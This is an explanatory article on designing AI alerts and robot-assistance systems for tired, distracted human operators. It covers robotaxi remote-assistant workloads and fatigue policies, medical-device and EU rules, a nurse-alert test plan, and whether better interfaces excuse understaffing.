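A late answer does little harm if the robot is waiting somewhere safe. A delivery robot beside a fallen tree can usually stay there, but a car in a junction blocks other people. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith writes that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably shouldn't count as highly automated. Several companies told Markey's office that their vehicles often pull over if they can't communicate with an assistant in time. Vehicles should also pull over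 when the connection works but all the assistants are busy. A car in gridlock may have nowhere to go, so it is better to ask for help before entering the junction.

When many requests have the same cause, the operator should be able to answer them all at once. Waymo can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmation requests. In the hypothetical fleet, if four-fifths of the requests concerned dark traffic lights and one decision settled them all, the load would fall from 166 requests a minute to 33. A wrong shared answer would affect every car in the area, so a second person should check it. This adds little work because there is only one answer to check.

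The order in which operators answer requests also matters. Smith says that some companies have inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can lengthen delays even more than a staff shortage would. If one robotaxi is blocking three others, answering the three first achieves nothing. A car blocking an ambulance should come before all of them, and calls from emergency services need their own staff so that a surge of routine questions can't delay them. Waymo told the city it had created a system for prioritising problems.

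A warning should come early enough for a company to call in more staff or take some cars off the road. Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. That should help, but assistants are already getting busy by the time requests rise. In San Francisco, traffic lights had been failing for five hours before the surge, so an alert based on the power cut itself could have come much earlier. In the hypothetical fleet, 70 assistants with a fan-out of 11 can support 770 cars, so parking about 60 of the 829 would stop the queue from growing. If answers took 40 seconds, the company would have to park about 230.

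A team large enough to handle a surge of requests will have little to do most of the time, and people who have waited for hours may respond slowly when the requests come. Supervisors could fill the time with work they can drop immediately, such as reviewing recorded journeys. Handling customer complaints by phone is a poor choice because a supervisor can't easily hang up when several robots stop.

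## How do regulators and employers allow for tired and distracted staff?

Product rules require manufacturers to consider the people who will use a device, but they rarely mention fatigue. Employers set the shifts, so a hospital can buy an alert that meets every product standard and give it to a nurse working a third night in a row, even though nobody has checked whether it works for someone that tired.

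### What the rules ask of designers

Five texts matter most for the nurse's alert and the supervisor's robots:

| | Binding? | Fatigue | Noise | Competing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on human factors | No | Not by name | Yes | Yes |
| FDA guidance on decision support | No | No | No | Only as time pressure |
| IEC 62366-1 | Not by itself | No separate requirement | As part of the use environment | As part of the use environment |
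| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from 2027 or 2028 | No | No | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes | Only noise from the machine | Not by name |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* in 2016. Its list of user characteristics includes stamina and mental and emotional state, which could cover tiredness. It is more explicit about surroundings, warning that noise can drown out an alarm or make two alarms hard to tell apart. It recommends recreating distractions and multitasking in tests if they could affect how people use the device. Manufacturers may use other methods, but the FDA can ask for better evidence before it allows a device onto the market.

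FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* explains which software counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, some software for clinicians isn't regulated as a device if the clinicians can independently review the reasons for its advice. FDA thinks people making urgent decisions may not have time for that, so it normally treats software that alerts them to a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as a device. In January 2026, FDA revised the guidance to relax its treatment of some software that gives a single recommendation, but kept the concern about urgent decisions. The same reasoning would apply to a nurse who has time to review the advice but is too tired to do it well, though the guidance doesn't cover that case.

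Under IEC 62366-1, the international usability standard for medical devices, manufacturers describe the users and the place of use, work out which mistakes could cause harm, and test both early designs and the finished device. An accurate description of a night ward would include dim light, noise and interruptions, which a manufacturer can more easily leave out of its tests if it writes only "hospital ward". The standard is voluntary, but regulators accept compliance with it as evidence that a manufacturer has met binding duties. In the EU, for example, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of mistakes caused by the device's ergonomics or surroundings.

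Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible while the system is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard its output and stop it. The article doesn't mention fatigue, noise or other tasks. One could argue that a system only a rested person can oversee doesn't meet the requirement when its overseer is tired, but no court has had the chance to decide this. A separate article requires employers to give overseers training, authority and "the necessary support", which might include enough time.

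These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date would probably apply to the nurse's alert.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is the only one of the five that mentions fatigue. Manufacturers must reduce the operator's fatigue and psychological stress as far as possible, partly by avoiding monitoring that requires long concentration. They must also design the interface to suit the operators they can expect. The directive it replaces contains similar duties. A control desk where someone must watch twenty live video feeds would be hard to defend under the regulation. It would probably cover a delivery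 robot, but it excludes ordinary road vehicles. Medical devices are covered by a separate law, so the clearest duty to prevent fatigue doesn't help much on a hospital ward.

Rules on working hours cover some of what product rules leave out. The EU Working Time Directive gives workers at least 11 hours' rest in every 24 and limits night workers to an average of 8 hours in 24, but it allows exceptions for hospitals. US federal rules limit truck drivers to 11 hours of driving before they must rest, but this limit doesn't cover remote assistants because they aren't driving.

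### How to test an interface

FDA's human factors guidance recommends that participants in a final test resemble the real users, work with the finished interface and carry out every critical task. A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if someone did it wrongly or not at all. The guidance suggests at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. The manufacturer's employees are a poor choice because they know the product too well.

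Job titles are not enough to define a group. In Hagland's (2026) interview, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise said a hospital redesigning its emergency room should involve a triage nurse as well as a specialist in nursing software. For a night-time alert, the participants should be nurses who work nights, including newly qualified nurses and agency staff, who may not know the ward's routines.

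Fifteen people are enough to find common faults. If a fault trips up a share *q* of nurses, the chance that it appears at least once among *n* participants is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

A test with 15 participants has a 79% chance of revealing a fault that affects one nurse in ten, but only a 26% chance of revealing one that affects one in fifty. Even if all 15 do the task perfectly, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 18%. A test without errors is therefore weak evidence that an alert is safe on thousands of shifts.

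Testers can record a ward at night and play the sound back at its real volume, with other devices' alarms going off. They should script the interruptions so that every participant gets the same phone call at the same step. Otherwise, one nurse might make more mistakes than another just because she was interrupted more often.

Tired participants are harder to arrange. Testers can test nurses straight after a real night shift, which is realistic, but some shifts will have been much worse than others. A simulated night shift gives testers more control but costs more. Testers can also restrict people's sleep beforehand, so they know how much sleep each person has lost, but this leaves out the effects of a night's work. In all three cases, someone else should drive the participants home.

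### A test plan for the nurse's alert

Suppose a manufacturer wants to test the message "Bed 4: breathing rate up from 14 to 26, check now", which appears beside the syringe with a short sound. The numbers that follow are invented.

In the first stage, 15 night nurses use the alert system in a mock ward with six beds, occupied by actors and mannequins. For 90 minutes, each nurse gives medication, answers patients and writes notes while a phone rings and pumps beep. Seven alerts arrive and only one is right, which matches the 14% in the earlier example of 1,000 patients. If every alert were right, the nurses would quickly learn to trust them and the test would be too easy. However, nurses on a real ward would get far fewer than seven alerts from one system in 90 minutes, so the nurses in the test will expect alerts.

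The correct alert arrives while the nurse is drawing up the antibiotic. Observers count errors on these critical tasks:

| Critical task | What counts as an error |
|---|---|
| Notice the message | No response within two minutes |
| Find the right patient | Going to another bed first |
| Make the medication safe | Leaving a filled syringe unlabelled |
| Check the patient | Not counting breaths |
| Get help | No call within five minutes of the alert |
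| Finish the antibiotic | A wrong dose or a missed step |

The list includes the third and last tasks because an alert about one patient can harm another. Observers also note near misses, such as a nurse who walks towards bed 5 and then turns round. Afterwards they ask each nurse what happened, because not hearing the sound and assuming it was false are problems that need different fixes.

Another session should include an alert where the usual response would be wrong. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an emergency nurse in Nevada, Adam Hart, whose patient had low blood pressure and a sepsis alert. The protocol called for intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter, realised the patient's kidneys might not cope, and refused a senior colleague's instruction to give the fluids. A doctor then ordered a different treatment. This is Hart's account, and the hospital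 wouldn't comment. Testers could recreate the case to see whether the alert's wording allows a nurse, especially a tired one, to object.

The first stage may show that the message disappears too soon, or that its sound resembles a pump's. The manufacturer fixes these faults, then runs the second stage, which compares nurses when tired with the same nurses when rested. Forty nurses each do one session during the day after normal sleep and another at 5 a.m. near the end of a simulated night shift. Half do the night session first, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. A sleep diary and a three-minute reaction test show whether the nurses were more tired at night.

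Suppose 4 of the 40 nurses miss the correct alert when rested and 12 miss it when tired. If two miss it both times, ten miss it only when tired and two only when rested. If tiredness made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. With only 15 nurses, a similar result might be four to one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 38% of the time, so the second stage needs more people than the usual minimum.

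The manufacturer could then keep the message on the screen and send it to a colleague after two minutes. It should repeat the night session with new nurses, because those who have missed the alert will be looking out for it.

### What rested volunteers miss

A daytime test with rested volunteers would have found 4 missed alerts in 40 instead of 12. A message that disappears after five seconds could also pass such a test, even though a tired nurse's attention might lapse for longer.

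Even a test session at night can make an alert look safer than it is. Nurses who know they are being watched may make an extra effort for 90 minutes, as the sleep-deprived students in Berlin seem to have done. The nurses also haven't spent months learning that the alert is usually wrong, and no real patient is waiting for pain relief. The session is therefore better evidence that a design fails than that it is safe.

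So hospitals also need to monitor how AI systems work in use. Sridhar, in *The Human Side of AI Medical Devices*, argues that manufacturers should monitor how clinicians interact with a system after its release, because clinicians' trust in it can rise or fall with experience. A hospital could compare response times to the nurse's alert at each hour of the night, without recording which nurse was slow.

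UC Davis Health, a Californian hospital system, did something similar with the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs. It ran the sensor alongside its existing monitors for about a year, then decided not to adopt it because the alerts had no clear advantage. According to Scientific American, the nurse Melissa Beebe found the alerts vague and often followed them up without finding a problem. She says nurses were spotting the sickest patients' problems much sooner themselves. Comparing a new alert with what staff already notice is a harder test than asking whether they can use it.

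### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026 Senator Markey asked seven companies how long their remote assistants work and how the companies manage fatigue, distraction and mistakes. For Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gave one of the fuller answers. The senator's office published all seven replies together:

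| | Shift | Breaks | Fatigue | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night, three or four days a week | Lunch and others, away from the desk | Training, time off for fatigue, reporting without retaliation | Limits on phones and irrelevant conversation |
| May Mobility | 8¼ hours, daytime | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus lunch | Questionnaire and manager's check before each shift | Quiet area, phones out of reach, no general web browsing |
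| Tesla | About 8½ hours, up to five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus lunch | Staff may stop if they report fatigue | Software to detect inattention |
| Waymo | About 9 hours, around the clock | Staff may log out when tired | Programme that assesses mental overload | No personal devices |
| Zoox | Not given | "Regular breaks" and lunch | Supervisors watch performance | No specific measures |
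| Nuro | Not given | Not given | A fatigue programme, with few details | Policies, with no details |
| Motional | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Aurora's shifts are the longest and include nights, when the body clock makes errors more likely. It also has the most detailed protections for people who report fatigue. Aurora says its trucks can pull over if nobody answers and will reject unsafe advice. Other companies say much the same about their cars.

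May Mobility asks staff in a questionnaire whether they are well rested and sober. People who have slept too little for weeks are poor judges of how impaired they are, so some tired staff will answer yes in good faith. Others may answer yes to avoid trouble, although the company says its fatigue measures are not disciplinary. Managers also look for signs of tiredness during the day and can take someone off duty. The frequent breaks are probably a better safeguard than the questionnaire because they don't depend on anyone's judgement.

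Tesla's fatigue policies seem to conflict. Its remote operators can stop working if they report symptoms of fatigue, but Tesla can also fire them for "drowsy or fatigued driving". Someone who has felt drowsy for the past hour might reasonably not report it. Fatigue also matters more at Tesla because its operators can, as a last resort, drive a car directly at up to 10 miles an hour.

When tired assistants log out, Waymo's system immediately takes them out of the pool and gives their tasks to others. This works well on a quiet night, but during a surge every departure makes the queue longer. Waymo also measures how quickly assistants handle requests and suspends them from live work immediately after a mistake, pending retraining. Timing assistants could encourage haste, and suspending them could discourage them from admitting errors, though the letter contains no evidence that either has happened.

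Zoox gave no hours, but unlike the others, it said it responds to overload by reducing each assistant's workload. It tracks how busy its assistants are and will bring in more of them, move work to another centre or reduce the number of available robotaxis.

The companies described their policies, but none said how many people had reported fatigue or how errors varied with hours on shift. Waymo's programme passed an outside audit of its training and working practices, but its letter doesn't mention any measurement of fatigue. Error rates for each hour of the shift would be more useful than the number of fatigue reports, because a low number could mean that staff are well rested or that they are afraid to speak up.

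The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey called the industry's practices a patchwork and urged the national road safety regulator to investigate. The senator also promised a bill setting standards for assistants' location and qualifications, connection delays, and reporting. The standards he listed did not include shift length or fatigue, although he had asked about both.

### Do better interfaces excuse understaffing?

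Many nurses object that a better interface treats the symptoms of a badly staffed ward. The strongest version of this objection is that the interface can make the staffing worse. If each patient causes 1.5 interruptions an hour, a nurse with four patients has six an hour. A new interface that removes a third of them brings this down to four, but if the hospital then gives the nurse six patients, the number goes back up to six. The hospital saves on staffing, while the nurse is interrupted as often as before and has two more patients to look after.

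Software that measures workload can also underestimate it. In National Nurses United's 2024 survey, as described by Advisory Board (2024), half of the nurses said their employers used algorithms to estimate how much care patients need. Of those nurses, 69% said their own assessments differed from the computer's. The estimates depend on nurses updating records as they work, which respondents called unrealistic with their patient loads. A ward too busy to update its records could therefore look quieter than it is, get fewer staff and fall further behind.

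Staff can find such a number hard to challenge. An intensive care nurse quoted in Kennedy and Cockerell's *I'm a neurology ICU nurse* said that a new scoring system gave patients "a seemingly random score that nobody understood". Nurses could no longer use a score to argue that a very sick patient needed a nurse's full attention.

Wells and Park, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, make a broader version of the argument. They say the United States has no shortage of nurses. According to 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news summary of their report, they think the real problem is understaffing caused by cost-cutting. Nurses told them that Timpani, scheduling software at the hospital company HCA, had assigned six shifts in a row and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. If the nurses are right, the software caused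 the kind of fatigue that other designers are trying to allow for.

Other nurses have made similar complaints. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse and union leader in Florida, told Wired that Timpani had changed more than half of 50 requested shifts, often putting them on consecutive days. On some recent shifts, Retzloff had to delay care for the sickest patients to guide four colleagues, all of them junior. HCA replied that nursing leaders make the final decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026).

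This evidence shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Wells and Park held focus groups with 16 nurses and a workshop with about 60, all from one union, and they acknowledge that the sample is small. HCA said that 16 union members can't show how well its software works, and that the software has saved managers a great deal of time. Timpani is a scheduling tool, so complaints about it don't show that better alerts lead hospitals to cut staff. That part of the objection rests mainly on an argument about incentives.

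In *America's health care crisis needs an AI efficiency revolution*, Sharma (2026) argues that hospitals should invest in efficiency next, because adding people to an inefficient process "simply gives the inefficiency more people to consume". This is a good argument for removing false alerts, but a hospital under financial pressure could also use it to avoid hiring.

Some fatigue and interruption remain at any staffing level. A nurse with two patients is still working against their body clock at 4 a.m., and patients will still call for help while the nurse is measuring a dose. False alerts waste time on well-staffed wards too. In Scientific American, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to check every one, which takes them away from patients already known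 to be at high risk. More nurses could share these checks, but about half would still be unnecessary.

Better tools could help with staffing. Semuels (2026), in *Stop Saying There's a Nursing Shortage*, suggests that the United States may have enough licensed nurses but too few willing to do increasingly demanding bedside jobs. If false alerts make those jobs worse, removing the alerts might persuade a few nurses to stay, though better staffing would probably persuade more.

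The reply shows that interface design is worth doing, but a hospital could still use a good interface to justify having fewer nurses. To prevent this, the hospital would have to fix the number of patients per nurse before it introduces the new system and agree not to raise it because of the results. It should also test the interface at that staffing level. A vendor's promise that one nurse can handle more patients is a claim about staffing, so it needs evidence about patients' outcomes as well as ratings of the screen's ease of use.

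### Rest, staffing or a better interface?

No trial seems to compare all three. Researchers have mostly studied them separately and measured different things, so nobody can rank them with confidence.

In a small randomised trial published in 2006, Smith-Coggins and colleagues gave some emergency doctors and nurses a chance to nap for 40 minutes at 3 a.m. At the end of the shift, the nap group had about three lapses on a reaction-time test, compared with about four in the other group. However, their memory was temporarily worse just after waking, so a hospital that offers naps should avoid sending staff alerts for a while after they wake up. The trial was too small to show an effect on patients.

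*Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) studied hospitals in Queensland, Australia, where a law limited many wards to four patients per nurse by day and seven at night. The odds of death fell by 11% in the hospitals covered by the law and did not fall significantly in the others. Having one fewer patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death. The government did not choose the hospitals at random, so other differences may have contributed. But the study measured deaths, so it is more relevant to patients than most tests of interfaces.

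It is easier to reduce interruptions than to show that they cause harm. In a 2017 trial in Sydney, Westbrook and colleagues introduced several measures on some wards, including "do not interrupt" vests for nurses to wear while giving medication. Interruptions unrelated to the medication fell from about 50 to 34 for every 100 doses. The trial wasn't designed to show whether patients were safer, and fewer than half of the nurses wanted to keep the vests.

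*Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) compared two schedules for trainee doctors in six children's intensive care units, one with shifts of 24 hours or more and one with shifts capped at 16 hours. The doctors on shorter shifts made more serious errors, 97 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79. But the shorter schedule also unintentionally gave each doctor more patients, 8.8 on average instead of 6.7, and the increase in errors was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for this. The extra patients probably cancelled out the benefit of the extra rest.

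A direct comparison would need many wards, covering all eight combinations of an extra nurse, a protected rest break and the new interface, each present or absent. It would have to count delayed treatment and medication errors. Even then, the effects of rest and staffing would be hard to separate, because someone has to look after a nurse's patients during the break.
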